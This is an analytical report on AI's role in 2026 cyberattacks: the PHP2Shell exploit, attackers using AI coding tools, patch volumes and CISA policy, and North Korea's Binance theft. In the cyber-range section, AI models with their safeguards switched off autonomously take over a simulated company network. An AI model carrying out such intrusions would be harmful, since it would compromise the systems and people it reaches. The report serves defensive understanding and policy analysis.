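The later stages of an attack were already fast. Programs that scan the internet for vulnerable machines are much older than today's AI models, and criminals have also saved time in ways that don't depend on AI. In 2022, a group that broke into a network typically took more than eight hours to hand its access to a second group, which might then install ransomware. By 2025 the median was 22 seconds, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. Mandiant, Google's incident response company, attributes the drop to closer partnerships between criminal groups, which used to sell access on underground forums.

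### PHP2Shell, from discovery to break-in

PHP2Shell is a good test of the claim because it is a new exploit of an old weakness. The flaws lie in how PHP cleans up after a request fails partway through. According to Sundararajan's *Black October*, researchers had raised the possibility of such attacks as early as 2004 but could not make one work. Tom's Hardware's *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (2026) reported that PHP's maintainers had known of the underlying problem for two years. They did not consider it urgent, and the foundation that maintains PHP has one full-time employee and 14 part-time contractors.

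The maintainers' judgment was reasonable at the time. The Vanguard USA's *PHP2Shell*, which summarizes reporting by WIRED, says people who looked at some of the problems in 2024 thought them too complex to exploit. Sagi Tzadik of Wiz, a security company that Google owns, said nobody had addressed the bug because no attacker could use it, "at least, not a human one". AI therefore helped mainly in the middle stages, by turning a known weakness into a working exploit.

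Calif, a small Californian security company, found the first flaw with help from an OpenAI model, and PHP's developers received the report on 1 August, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *PHP2Shell* (2026). Wiz independently found both flaws later that month, using models from Google and OpenAI. Daniel Card, a security consultant quoted in ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders*, pointed out that a person at Calif had decided where the model should look, starting from the 2004 bug. Tom's Hardware credited the discovery to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol without mentioning that person's role.

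PHP's developers had 81 days between the first report and the patch, but website owners had less than one day between the announcement and the patch, and much of the information had leaked by then. Fastly's *PHP2Shell* reconstructs the sequence, partly from the PHP Foundation's own review. The flaws' catalogue numbers began circulating on forums at about 15:00 UTC on 20 October, without technical details. At 19:30 PHP announced that a patch was coming the next day. About half an hour later, Calif accidentally published a video of its exploit working. The company deleted it, but copies spread. At 07:41 the next morning another company, Chainguard, released software containing the fix, more than six hours before the agreed time of 14:00.

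The attempt Amazon saw on 17 October, four days before the disclosure, reached MadPot, its worldwide network of decoy systems that record what attackers send them. According to CJ Moses, writing on Amazon's security blog, the attempt came through a commercial service that hides its users' addresses, which made Amazon think a real attacker was behind it. Amazon does not know how this attacker learned of the flaws. Someone may have leaked them, since several companies knew by then, or the attacker may have found them independently, as Wiz had done within weeks of Calif. Independent discovery would be more worrying, but there is no public evidence for or against it.

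The next attempts reached Amazon's decoys at about 02:00 on 21 October, six hours after the video appeared, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempt Detected Four Days Before Disclosure*. The most quoted numbers come from Cloudflare, which carries traffic for a large share of the world's websites. There were thousands of attempts before the patch, and Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, reported tens of thousands in the first 45 minutes after the announcement, hundreds of thousands within two hours, and eventually millions.

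The number of attempts is a very loose measure of attacks, however. By midday on 22 October, Fastly, which also filters web traffic, had stored about 250,000 requests from tools with PHP2Shell in their names, and about a third of them carried labels describing them as defensive checks. Many companies were testing their own servers. Amazon could not say whether the early attempts on its decoys would have worked on real systems.

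Most of the attempts probably failed. Modern systems place programs at random positions in memory, so an exploit that needs to find something there usually fails. AI made it easy to produce an exploit within hours, but Yotam Perkal of Pluto Security, quoted in TechRadar's *AWS says hackers tried to exploit PHP security issues days before fix* (2026), said most of the public exploits did not work reliably and many were "vibe coded", meaning people had let an AI write them and barely checked the result.

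Even experts had trouble telling attempted break-ins from successful ones. On 22 October the security company Sophos withdrew its report of a successful break-in because it had found only scanning and failed attempts, according to ConsumerAffairs' *PHP security update*. Cybernews' *PHP exploitation in full force* (2026) notes that Unit 42, the research team of the firewall maker Palo Alto Networks, also withdrew a claim that attackers had used PHP2Shell against a European government. The first confirmed success appeared on decoy servers run by a researcher, Adel Karimi, and a second expert checked his finding (Root.cz's *PHP2Shell je nyní úspěšně zneužíván v reálném prostředí*). On 26 October CISA added the flaw to its list of flaws that attackers are known to be using.

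The cybersecurity company Dream revealed the most serious break-ins after recovering the attackers' logs and tools. The attackers started with about 19,000 firewalls reachable from the internet and picked out 240 in the United States, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea that looked vulnerable. They broke into 24 of these and then into a management server. Three of the 25 systems belonged to an organization affiliated with the US government. Cybernews' *China-linked hackers exploit PHP2Shell to breach US government network* quotes Dream's Kfir Fleischer as saying that only about 10% of attempts succeeded, which he thought was low for attackers who had prepared their exploit for one particular product.

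These break-ins took place on 23 and 24 October, two to three days after the patch, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese Actor Compromises US Government Network Via Chained PHP2Shell*. Once the exploit was ready, breaking into a single firewall took less than 15 minutes. TechRadar wrote that researchers had documented the break-ins within nine days of the disclosure, but the attackers needed much less time than that to carry them out. Palo Alto Networks, which makes the firewalls, confirmed Dream's findings on 29 October.

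Tom's Guide's *Hackers breached 25 servers, including U.S. government-linked systems* cautioned that AI's exact role in the attack remained unclear. Dream found the AI coding tool Claude Code on the attackers' machines, along with hacking tools set up to use the Chinese models DeepSeek and Kimi. A skilled team could have done the attackers' extensive, careful preparation on the firewall software without AI, though perhaps not in two days.

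Three weeks after the patch, ITPro reported millions of attempts but only a handful of confirmed break-ins, and Card had seen no sign of mass exploitation. He added that nobody can see the whole internet and that earlier break-ins might still come to light. PHP2Shell is strong evidence that capable attackers can now break into a government-linked network two or three days after a flaw is published, but there is little evidence of the disaster many people expected that week, when about 70% of websites seemed to be at risk.

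### "Black October"

PHP2Shell was the best known of several alarms within a few days, and security workers started calling the month "Black October". One of the stranger alarms involved eMudhra, an Indian company that issues the digital certificates that websites use to prove their identity. The secret number behind such a certificate should be 116 digits long. On 20 October, according to Hindustan Times, the security teams of the major web browsers received an email signed "Wayne" with eight of these numbers, one of them just "4" and none longer than three digits.

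By 22 October, GitLab, a platform where programmers store and develop code, had announced a patch for a flaw that had been present in 12 years of releases and that it rated ten out of ten for severity. Oracle had patched a flaw in the programming language Java that it rated 9.1. Sundararajan reported that attackers had also tampered with a version of LiteLLM, a tool that connects programs to AI models, and that its maintainers quarantined that version within hours. Microsoft issued its largest update ever that month, covering more than 1,400 flaws.

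People in the industry were frightened. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, no longer thought "we will be able to fix all the bugs", and Jason Clinton, a deputy security chief at Anthropic, predicted a "tsunami of vulnerabilities" (UNN's *Cybersecurity experts sound the alarm over a new era of AI-powered hacking* (2026)). A Reddit user called the previous 48 hours the most serious in the history of cybersecurity, according to Daily Dot's *Is AI Making Cyberattacks Harder To Stop?* (2026).

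Most of the events behind the name Black October were disclosures of flaws, though there were some attacks. Daily Dot pointed out that a newly disclosed flaw has not necessarily been used by anyone. AI clearly helped to find the PHP flaws, but its part in the other discoveries is less certain. Hindustan Times wrote that people had probably used it to find the GitLab and Oracle flaws, and eMudhra said it had "possibly" turned up the weak keys. Black October most clearly shows how many serious flaws were disclosed at once, which is a problem for everyone who has to install the patches.

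### Time to exploit

The best-known measure of attackers' speed is the average time to exploit. Google's researchers take the flaws that attackers are known to have used, count the days from each patch to the first known attack, and average the results. The average fell from 63 days in 2018 to −1 day in 2024, and the estimate for 2025 is −7 days. A negative value means that, on average, the first known attack came before the patch.

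Patching is still worthwhile despite this average, which covers only flaws that attackers used. Google saw attackers use about one in 431 of the flaws disclosed in the first eight months of 2026. A few very early attacks can also lower the average sharply. If attackers used four flaws five days after their patches and a fifth flaw 60 days before its patch, the average would be −8 days, but an owner who installed each patch within four days of its release would have been safe from four of the five attacks.

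Zero-days, which by definition have a negative time to exploit, made up most of the exploited flaws in 2025. Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues at Google (2026) counted 90 that year, compared with 78 in 2024 and 100 in 2023, so zero-days were not becoming steadily more common. The average time to exploit must also have fallen partly because attackers used other flaws sooner, or used zero-days for longer before anyone noticed.

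AI cannot explain most of the drop from 63 days to −7, because nearly all of it happened between 2018 and 2024, before AI models could do much of this work. The drop mostly reflects other changes, such as better organized attackers with more money, so it is weak evidence of AI's effect on security.

The 2025 estimate is the latest in the series, and Mandiant will probably publish a 2026 figure in its next annual report. That figure may be confusing, because the average could rise towards zero in a year when attackers became faster. Attackers are now using many more flaws that already have patches, and each of these adds a positive number to the average, even if the attack came only two days after the patch.

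Individual cases are more informative for now. An AI research agent found a flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access products, which companies use to give staff and technicians access to their systems. One group of attackers was exploiting the flaw within four days of its disclosure, and five more groups were doing so within seven. Together with the two or three days for PHP2Shell, this suggests that owners of important internet-facing systems have a few days, or sometimes no time, to install a patch.

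### The AI Security Institute's test

Attackers often did not have the best AI available, so real attacks don't necessarily show what the strongest models can do. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, measures this using cyber ranges. On 1 December 2026, it reported that two OpenAI models had solved its hardest range.

The range, called Zero Energy, imitates the network of a company that does secret commercial research. Experts spent five months building it with help from the American security company SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre helped review the design. The corporate, management and research parts of the network each had their own system of accounts and permissions. Unlike the institute's earlier ranges, Zero Energy had no chain of deliberate weaknesses leading to the goal, so a model had to find its own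 way in. The institute told the models only their objective, which was to gain administrative control of the research systems.

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed; an unrelated technical problem cut another short (Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*). The older GPT-5.6 Sol, which had helped with PHP2Shell, failed every time. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives median times and costs of 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, and 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

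The institute had not expected any model released in 2026 to manage this, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The news in April was that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview could solve The Last Ones, a weaker range with 32 steps and a planted route. Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reported that it succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and a later version in 6 of 10. Eight months after that first success, models were finding their own way through a much harder network every time.

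The security company Irregular, which tests whether models can find and exploit unknown flaws in real software and hardware, also found a large jump. Its paper *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the success rate on challenges it rated easy rose from 14% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 63% for GPT-6 Astra, and on hard ones from 17% to 39%. Neither model solved any challenges in the most difficult category.

Several conditions made Zero Energy easier than a real attack. The institute had switched off the safeguards that normally make these models refuse such work. The network had automatic protection software, but no security staff or AI system watched for intruders and responded to them. One of Windows' protections was off because it did not work well in the simulation, and the systems lacked patches from September 2026 onwards. The biggest problem was a setup error that let the models reach internal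 systems from the start, though without any passwords, when they were supposed to break in from outside first. In effect, the test measured what an attacker can do after gaining initial access to a network.

In other ways the test was harder than real life. Zero Energy had no real users to trick and none of what Help Net Security called "legacy clutter". Luckey's warning was about outdated systems, which most real companies have. A model that can take over a modern, carefully built network could presumably take over a neglected one more easily, as long as nobody was monitoring it.

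Peter Haigh, a senior technical official at the National Cyber Security Centre, called the result a significant step up, but said it did not prove that AI could reliably break into any well-protected organization or get past a capable security team. His agency told British organizations to treat any assessment of their cyber risk from 2025 or earlier as out of date.

Luckey couldn't have known this result when he spoke, and it does not show what attackers were doing in November. Ordinary criminals cannot easily get these models without safeguards, but that may soon change. The institute expects models that anyone can download and run to have similar abilities in 2027, according to Fakti's *OpenAI model solves Britain’s toughest cyber test*. People who run a model on their own computers can remove its safeguards.

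### Break-ins that need no new exploit

This matters less if attackers don't need better exploits. Many break-ins start with a stolen password, a convincing phone call or a badly configured device.

The data strongly support this objection. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026), based on more than 500,000 hours of work on break-ins in 2025, found that attackers got in through exploits in 32% of cases. Voice phishing, in which a caller talks an employee into giving access, accounted for 11%, and email phishing for 6%. So about two-thirds of break-ins began without an exploit. Mandiant did not consider 2025 a year in which breaches were "the direct result of AI", and blamed the vast majority on human and systemic failures.

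Skilled attackers also sometimes choose easier methods. AWS's *Amazon Threat Intelligence identifies Russian cyber threat group targeting Western critical infrastructure* (2025) described a Russian state-sponsored group that had exploited fewer software flaws over the years and turned to misconfigured devices at the edge of its victims' networks. This gave it the same access with less effort and less risk of exposure.

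Attackers also still use long-known flaws. The group that broke into the 25 servers combined PHP2Shell with a Linux flaw that had been public since May, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese hackers used VMware ESX zero-day* (2026). But the three flaws that Mandiant encountered most often in its 2025 investigations had all started as zero-days.

There is a good reply to this objection, but it does not remove it. Exploits are still the most common single way for attackers to get in, as they have been for six years. Mandiant's figures also stop at the end of 2025, before the models that did so well in the British tests existed. Google recorded about 70% more exploited flaws per month on average in the first eight months of 2026 than in 2025, so the 2026 investigations could produce quite different figures.

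AI also speeds up attacks that use no exploit. Between 11 January and 18 February 2026, a Russian-speaking criminal with limited skills used commercial AI services to help find and break into more than 600 FortiGate firewalls in over 55 countries. AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026) reported no sign that the attacker had exploited a flaw in them. The firewalls had weak passwords, no second login step and management pages open to the internet.

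That case supports a broader warning than Luckey's, which was about exploits. It also suggests that faster exploits matter most to organizations that have secured their passwords and rely on installing each patch before anyone can use the flaw. An organization with weak passwords gains little from patching a day sooner, because attackers can already get in.

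## Why old systems are slow to fix, and break when hurried

Even organizations with good passwords have to install patches, and most take far longer to do so than attackers need to exploit the flaws. The PHP2Shell attackers got into a government-linked network two or three days after the patch came out. CISA keeps a list of flaws already used in attacks, which owners have the most reason to fix quickly. In 2025, organizations took a median of 43 days to finish fixing them, according to Verizon's annual study of data breaches, quoted in CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way*.

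The median of 43 days probably understates how long organizations take to fix these flaws. They completely fixed only 26% of them that year, down from 38% the year before, and the median presumably excludes fixes that were never finished. The figures also predate the large rise in patches in the second half of 2026. Verizon's figures cover organizations in general, so the problem Luckey described in "old, outdated systems" may affect newer systems too.

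### From patch to fix

A bank or an airline has thousands of machines running programs that depend on one another. Updating them takes engineers more work than updating a phone, which installs its own updates overnight.

Owners start by working out which of their systems contain the flaw. This can be hard because software is often built into other products. When the PHP2Shell attackers broke into firewalls, some of the owners probably did not know their firewalls contained PHP.

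Next, the engineers install the patch on a test copy of the system and see whether everything still works. They then schedule it for the real system, often at night or on a weekend, because many patches require a restart. They begin with a few machines and move on to larger groups, watching for errors. If something breaks, they return to the earlier version.

These precautions can take weeks, but patches do go wrong. In September 2026 Microsoft had to issue an emergency patch to repair what its monthly update had broken, according to Tom's Guide's *Microsoft just patched a record 1,400+ flaws*. The precautions don't always work, as Microsoft's July gateway fix showed.

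Fixing an old system can take longer at every step. Its maker may have stopped issuing patches, leaving nothing to install. Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (2026) reports that Microsoft had planned to stop updating Windows 10 in October 2025, but added a year after protests and later quietly added another. Owners of less popular software can't count on such extensions.

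An old system may have no test copy, because nobody sells the hardware any more or a second set would cost too much. The first real test of a fix then happens on the system everyone is using.

At the House hearing on 18 November, Clayton said that patches, upgrades and new hardware can require engineers to take a system offline and restart it, according to CBS News' *"No indication" recent outages are related to coordinated cyberattacks, officials say*. There is no convenient time to do this for services that run day and night, such as air traffic control. A restart can also fail, as it did that week when some of the NSA's systems did not come back.

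The programmers who understand an old system also retire, and their successors may not know what else depends on the part they are changing. AI doesn't necessarily solve this. *'A failure of implementation': AI played a key role in some outages* (Forlini, 2026) quotes Amit Shah, who runs InstaLILY AI, as saying that a model can find a flaw in seconds without identifying what else will break when someone fixes it.

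Networks that mix old and new equipment may be the hardest to fix. Matishak reported that Clayton told the committee he could see systems from many decades in the hearing room itself, and that such combinations make upgrades difficult. The FAA's failure also involved a mix of old and new equipment.

### Eight times as many fixes

Microsoft issues most of its patches once a month, on Patch Tuesday. In October 2025 it announced a record 170, according to Sophos' *October Patch Tuesday beats January ’25 record* (2025). In October 2026 it fixed about 1,400 flaws.

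The monthly number of flaws rose suddenly in 2026. ID.nl's *Patch Tuesday oktober 2026* (2026) gives counts from the Zero Day Initiative, a program that pays researchers for reporting flaws: 163 in April, 208 in June, 621 in July, 398 in August, 972 in September and 1,415 in October. The November total was over 1,200, nearly 20 times that of a year earlier, according to the security company Qualys in CNA's *Patching in the AI age* (2026). Microsoft attributes the growth to AI, including its own system of more than a hundred specialized agents that search its code for flaws.

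This has created a lot of work. Forlini reports that Bank of America hired 1,000 contractors to help 3,000 of its own staff patch flaws that Anthropic's Mythos model had exposed. Most organizations could not do anything similar. Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft Breaks Patch Tuesday Record Again with 1400+ CVEs* (2026) cites a British survey in which 22% of security chiefs had called in sick or booked a holiday to avoid Patch Tuesday.

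But Microsoft bundles its fixes, so 1,400 fixes require far fewer than 1,400 separate jobs. October's fixes came in 176 updates, 39 of them for Windows, according to Splashtop's *Octobre 2026 Le Patch Tuesday bat à nouveau le record du CVE* (2026). A reader commenting on the Krebs on Security article argued that the number of updates to test has therefore hardly changed, though each one now alters more code and so is more likely to break something. That seems right. Bundling also makes an update harder to undo, because removing one bad fix means removing all the good ones that came with it.

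### How long exposed, and how likely to break

Suppose attackers start using a flaw two days after its patch appears. An organization that installs the patch on day 30 is exposed to attack for 28 days, while one that installs it on day 3 is exposed for one day. Patching ten times faster therefore cuts exposure 28-fold.

The gain is proportionally smaller if attackers start before the patch exists. If they start a week early, which Google estimates was the average for 2025, the slow organization is exposed for 37 days and the fast one for 10, because neither can install the patch during that first week.

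The other calculation concerns the patches themselves. Let p be the chance that a patch causes a failure. The chance that it causes none is 1 − p, and the chance that n patches in a row all cause none is (1 − p)^n. So the chance of at least one failure is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If one patch in a thousand causes trouble (p = 0.1%), the chance of at least one problem is about 16% with 170 patches and about 75% with 1,400. An owner who installs all 1,400 should expect trouble in most months, even though each patch is as safe as before.

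These percentages are only an illustration, because the 0.1% is invented. If p were 0.01%, they would be about 2% and 13%. The formula also assumes that patches fail independently. Two patches that work well alone may clash, which makes a failure more likely, while several patches to the same program may fail together, which makes a month with any failure less likely. No organization uses every Microsoft product, so none installs every patch. With p at 0.1%, an organization that needed a tenth of the patches would install 140 and have a 13% chance of a failure. If that p applied to each bundled update instead of each fix, October's 176 updates would have only a 16% chance of causing a failure.

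Some evidence suggests that the real danger is well below 75%. Rob Karas, a CISA official, said on 18 November that his team had compared a week of network outages with the previous 52 weeks and found them up only "a little bit", according to MeriTalk's *CISA Official* (2026). If hurried patches were breaking systems everywhere, the increase should have been much larger. His comparison covers just one week, probably the one before the Chase and NSA failures, and the year he compared it with includes several months of heavy patching. Still, it is a good reason to doubt that patches have caused widespread outages.

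### Which patches to hurry

The owner of an old system can patch it quickly and risk breaking it, or test the patch carefully and leave the system open to attack for longer. Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance, a non-profit, compared this to repairing a bridge, where closing it to traffic is disruptive but a collapse is worse.

How long to test a patch depends on the flaw it fixes. For example, if an extra day of testing would cut the chance of a failure from 0.1% to 0.05%, and a failure would do as much harm as a break-in, the extra day is worthwhile only if the chance of a break-in that day is below 0.05%. A serious break-in usually does more harm than a failed patch, so the actual threshold would be lower.

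For most flaws, the danger on any given day is tiny. Josh Bressers of the security company VulnCheck counted 100,000 flaws disclosed in 2026 by mid-November and knew of attacks using 1,363 of them, or about one in 73. That is a higher share than Google found. By mid-October, CISA had added only 26 Microsoft flaws to its list that year, out of more than 4,000 the company had fixed. But for a few flaws, the danger is far above the threshold. Within two days, the PHP2Shell attackers got into a tenth of the firewalls they had targeted.

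So an organization can rush a few patches and install the rest more slowly. The 75% figure therefore matters much less, provided the organization can tell which flaws are urgent. Microsoft is trying to help by sorting its fixes into "risk cohorts", groups based on the kinds of systems they affect, according to Cybernews' *Microsoft fixes 1,400+ vulnerabilities in October, exceeding 2025’s annual total* (2026). But a flaw is added to a list of those already used in attacks only after someone has exploited it. CISA added PHP2Shell to its list two days after the break-ins at the government-linked network had ended.

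Owners can also limit the damage from a bad patch by rolling it out in stages. An organization with 1,000 servers might patch 10 on the first day, 100 on the second and the other 890 on the third. If the patch breaks something at once, 10 servers fail instead of 1,000. But if attackers start on the second day, the last 890 servers are open to them for a day. Staging works badly against faults that appear only under heavy load, as Microsoft found.

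While engineers test a fix, they can put a temporary filter in front of the vulnerable system to block requests that look like the exploit. They can add it within hours, often without touching the old software, and remove it easily if it causes trouble. But the filter blocks only the attacks its makers thought of, so attackers may find a variant that gets past it.

Systems that nobody can patch are good candidates for isolation. Another reader replied to the comment on the Krebs on Security article, describing factories where old PCs control expensive machine tools through circuit cards that modern Windows doesn't support. The owners keep these PCs because the machine tools still work, but they keep them off the network. An anonymous comment is weak evidence, though the practice makes sense. A bank can't isolate its payment system this way because customers need to reach it.

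Replacement is the only lasting remedy for a system that no longer receives patches. It is among the ten measures the FBI recommends to organizations, according to EdexLive's *White House plans cyber overhaul, expands hiring*. But replacement is slow and expensive, and it can cause the kind of failure it is meant to prevent. The router in El Dorado, for example, was part of a replacement program.

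### The three-day rule

CISA (2026) applied similar reasoning in June, when it issued Binding Operational Directive 26-04 to civilian federal agencies. For each flaw, agencies must check whether the affected system is reachable from the internet, whether attackers are already using the flaw, whether an attack could be fully automated, and whether it would give the attacker total or only partial control.

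The answers determine the deadline, which is 3 days, 14 days, 60 days or the next system upgrade, according to 陳 (2026) in *美國CISA改漏洞管理規則，最高風險漏洞3天內須修補*. Weekends count toward the deadline. For the most urgent flaws, agencies must also check whether someone has already broken in. According to Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk*, CISA's guidance is to save evidence before patching, because anything in a computer's memory disappears when the computer loses power. An agency can change its deadline by taking the system off the internet.

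Agencies have until 7 December 2026 to meet these timelines, according to Mondaq's *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026). CISA was already using a three-day deadline in October. On the 13th, Microsoft patched a Windows flaw that attackers were exploiting, and CISA told agencies to fix it by the 16th.

Chris Butera, a senior CISA official, defended the rule, saying it saves effort. At one large agency that CISA studied, only 1% of flaws fell under the three-day deadline, while 60% could wait for the next upgrade. Tod Beardsley, who used to run CISA's list of exploited flaws, expected three-day deadlines to be frequent and was "dubious" that more than a hundred agencies could meet them. The lawyers writing for Mondaq called the timelines "bordering on unrealistic".

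The agencies' record supports the doubters. An earlier directive told 102 agencies to secure their cloud services by June 2025, and 86% missed the deadline. Eight months later, 76% still had not complied, according to an inspector general's audit summarized in *The Directive Was Binding. The Compliance Was Optional* (2026) on Bureaucracy Times, a small website. CISA cannot punish agencies that don't comply. The comparison is imperfect because configuring a whole cloud system is a bigger job than installing one patch, but the agencies had months to do it rather than three days.

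The directive also helps least with old systems, where Luckey's warning is strongest. It offers little for flaws that have no patch, which are common in old software. And "the next system upgrade" may be many years away for a legacy system whose owner has no plans to upgrade it.

CISA sets less urgent deadlines for systems deep inside a network. It argues that attackers usually move around there by using stolen passwords and exploiting badly configured settings, so agencies do better to divide up their networks and strengthen logins, according to Help Net Security's *CISA orders federal agencies to "patch smarter"* (2026). That fits what investigators have found about break-ins. The argument would be weaker if attackers with AI became good at finding new flaws in internal systems, as the models did in the British tests.

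### The cuts at CISA

CISA wrote this rule after losing about a third of its staff. Representative James Walkinshaw, a Virginia Democrat, says buyouts, layoffs and budget cuts have shrunk the agency from nearly 3,400 employees to roughly 2,200 (Newsroom America, *Walkinshaw Presses DHS Secretary on CISA Staffing After Nationwide Outages*, 2026). Other accounts put the loss at about 1,000. At the hearing on the outages, Mullin could not tell Walkinshaw how many fully onboarded employees the agency had.

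CISA's budget has shrunk too. A January 2026 funding bill included $2.6 billion for the agency, down from about $3 billion when Trump returned to office, according to Nextgov's *CISA budget bill would require agency to maintain ‘sufficient’ staffing levels* (2026). In the spring, the administration proposed cutting CISA's programs by another $700 million, more than a quarter of the $2.6 billion. Congress has yet to decide, and the agency's current funding runs out in December, as Mother Jones pointed out.

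In its defense, the administration says it is now rebuilding. The White House listed its measures on 25 November in *President Trump Unleashes Whole-of-Government Effort to Protect America's Critical Infrastructure* (2026). CISA has waived its hiring limits, added more than 200 people in critical roles and expects to add over 400 more in the coming months, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Is Rebuilding US Cyber Defences After More Than 1,000 Staff Left* (2026). A separate program has hired nearly 500 engineers from private companies to secure government systems. The list also includes the three-day rule and CI Fortify, a program that helps operators keep essential services running through a major disruption. White House spokeswoman Liz Huston said Trump had made cybersecurity "a top national security priority", according to Townhall's *How the White House Is Leveling Up Cybersecurity Efforts*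 (2026).

Officials have also defended the cuts, saying that a smaller CISA would concentrate on its core work of protecting federal networks and critical infrastructure. They accused the agency of censorship in its earlier work on misinformation. Mullin insisted that the agency had "not missed a mission", and Walkinshaw asked why, in that case, it needed hundreds more people.

Mullin's claim is hard to reconcile with a November 2025 staff memo from CISA's then-acting director, Madhu Gottumukkala. The memo said the loss of personnel had "limited CISA's ability to fully support national security imperatives" and that about 40% of jobs in key areas were vacant, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Cuts only to work against misinformation would not have left such a gap. At least one Republican has criticized the administration too. Don Bacon, who chairs a House subcommittee on cyber matters, said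 it had weakened CISA and should be expanding it, according to MeriTalk's *Bacon, Walkinshaw Push Congress to Strengthen CISA Amid Rising AI Cyber Threats*.

The new hires may still leave CISA short of the 2,800 people Mullin said in June that it needed. If Walkinshaw's figure of 2,200 already includes the 200 recent arrivals, another 400 would bring the agency to 2,600. The White House did not say what the total would be.

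These cuts probably did not cause the November outages, since CISA does not install patches at JPMorgan Chase or routers for the FAA. Its staff shortage matters more for smaller organizations, such as water utilities and local governments, which have few specialists of their own and rely on it to tell them which flaws are urgent.

### Warnings, a clearinghouse and four bills

At the 18 November hearing, Mullin proposed that companies warn customers before a large upgrade so they can prepare. He planned a phone call with industry representatives and stressed that he was "not pressuring" anyone. His stated reason was the amount of fear online, but notice would also have practical benefits. An airline that knew its email provider was about to make an important change could postpone any risky work of its own planned for that day.

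However, notice of a security patch can help attackers. The PHP2Shell video leaked by accident soon after PHP's developers gave notice of their patch, which shows how quickly the public may learn where to look for the flaw once customers are told that a fix is coming. Mullin's plan would work better for ordinary upgrades, such as the FAA's new routers, than for urgent patches.

The government already had a program for coordinating patches, Gold Eagle, which the White House launched in July 2026. It collects reports of flaws from agencies and companies, ranks them and helps arrange fixes. It can't order a company to patch anything, and at launch the administration had not said which agency would run it, according to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026). Experts interviewed for Geller's *AI-powered vulnerability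 clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026) thought the government's promises were overblown but that the program could help organizations decide what to patch first. That help would be useful because attackers use so few flaws.

ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats* describes four bills introduced the same week as the hearing. The most relevant is the ROOT CAUSE Act, which would create a board inside CISA to investigate major cyber incidents and recommend ways to prevent them. The board could not regulate anyone, and nobody would face legal liability because of its findings. That might make companies more candid than L3Harris and Juniper have been about the router. It's unclear, though, whether a failure with no attacker would count as a cyber incident.

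The other three bills would help agencies control the AI agents on their networks, bring outside AI specialists into CISA, and write into law the Department of Homeland Security's responsibility for the technology sector. Representative Andy Ogles cited the Outlook outage as a reason for the last one. None of the four bills would pay to replace old systems.

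## Who is attacking, and what they have gained

The only adversary Luckey named was North Korea, which he said was exploiting slow patching for money. An obvious example came on 29 October 2026, less than three weeks before he spoke, when hackers took about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange.

### North Korea's record year

Two days after the theft, the FBI blamed North Korea, specifically a group the bureau calls TraderTraitor, according to Help Net Security's *FBI pins $6.3 billion Binance crypto heist on North Korea* (2026). The FBI had already used the name in *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025), about a theft from another exchange in February 2025.

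Cryptocurrency payments go into public ledgers called blockchains, so investigators can follow stolen money from one account to the next. Chainalysis' *The $6.4 Billion Binance Exploit* (2026) based its case against TraderTraitor on how the money moved in the first few hours. TRM Labs, a rival company, reached the same conclusion within a day. Because both companies were studying the same ledgers, their agreement is a little weaker as evidence than two independent findings would be. The FBI may have other evidence, but IBTimes UK's *Who Is TraderTraitor?* points out that the FBI's announcement named no individuals and did not establish how the hackers got in.

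Kim Yo Jong, the sister of North Korea's leader, called the accusation "absurd". The day before the FBI's announcement, President Trump had said "We don't know" when reporters asked about North Korea's role. The attribution is probably right, because the thieves' methods closely match those of earlier North Korean thefts and few other groups have stolen on this scale.

TRM Labs' *North Korea Has Stolen USD 12.8 Billion in Crypto* reports that the country stole $7.4 billion in the first ten months of 2026 and has stolen $12.8 billion since 2017. Chainalysis counted $2.02 billion in North Korean thefts in 2025, out of $3.4 billion stolen worldwide, according to Dawn's *North Korea leads global crypto hacks with $2bn in 2025* (2025). Fortune (2026) attributes the same North Korean total, and the same 51% rise on the year before, to the security company CrowdStrike, so both figures probably come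 from the same data.

The companies disagree more about earlier years. Excluding 2026, TRM's total is $5.4 billion, while Chainalysis had counted at least $6.75 billion by the end of 2025. Incident counts also differ. Chainalysis' figures imply about a dozen North Korean thefts in 2025, but a third company, Elliptic, linked more than 30 to the country. The annual totals are still fairly reliable, because a few huge thefts that nobody overlooks account for most of the money.

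The Binance theft makes up about 86% of the 2026 total. Without it, North Korea would have taken about $1 billion, half of what Chainalysis counted for 2025. In the first six months of 2026, its hackers took $643 million, down from $1.7 billion a year earlier, according to CoinGeek's *North Korean hackers stole two-thirds of crypto in 2026*. AI models improved a great deal in those six months, so the figures reflect one enormous theft rather than a steady rise in theft as AI gets better.

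### How the thieves got into Binance

The attack on Binance took five months. It began in June, when an engineer on the team that manages the company's wallets, the accounts where it keeps cryptocurrency, used a search engine to look for a developer tool and downloaded a version that contained malware, according to *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026). Binance noticed, replaced his computer and reset his passwords, but the attackers had already learned what he worked on and who his colleagues were.

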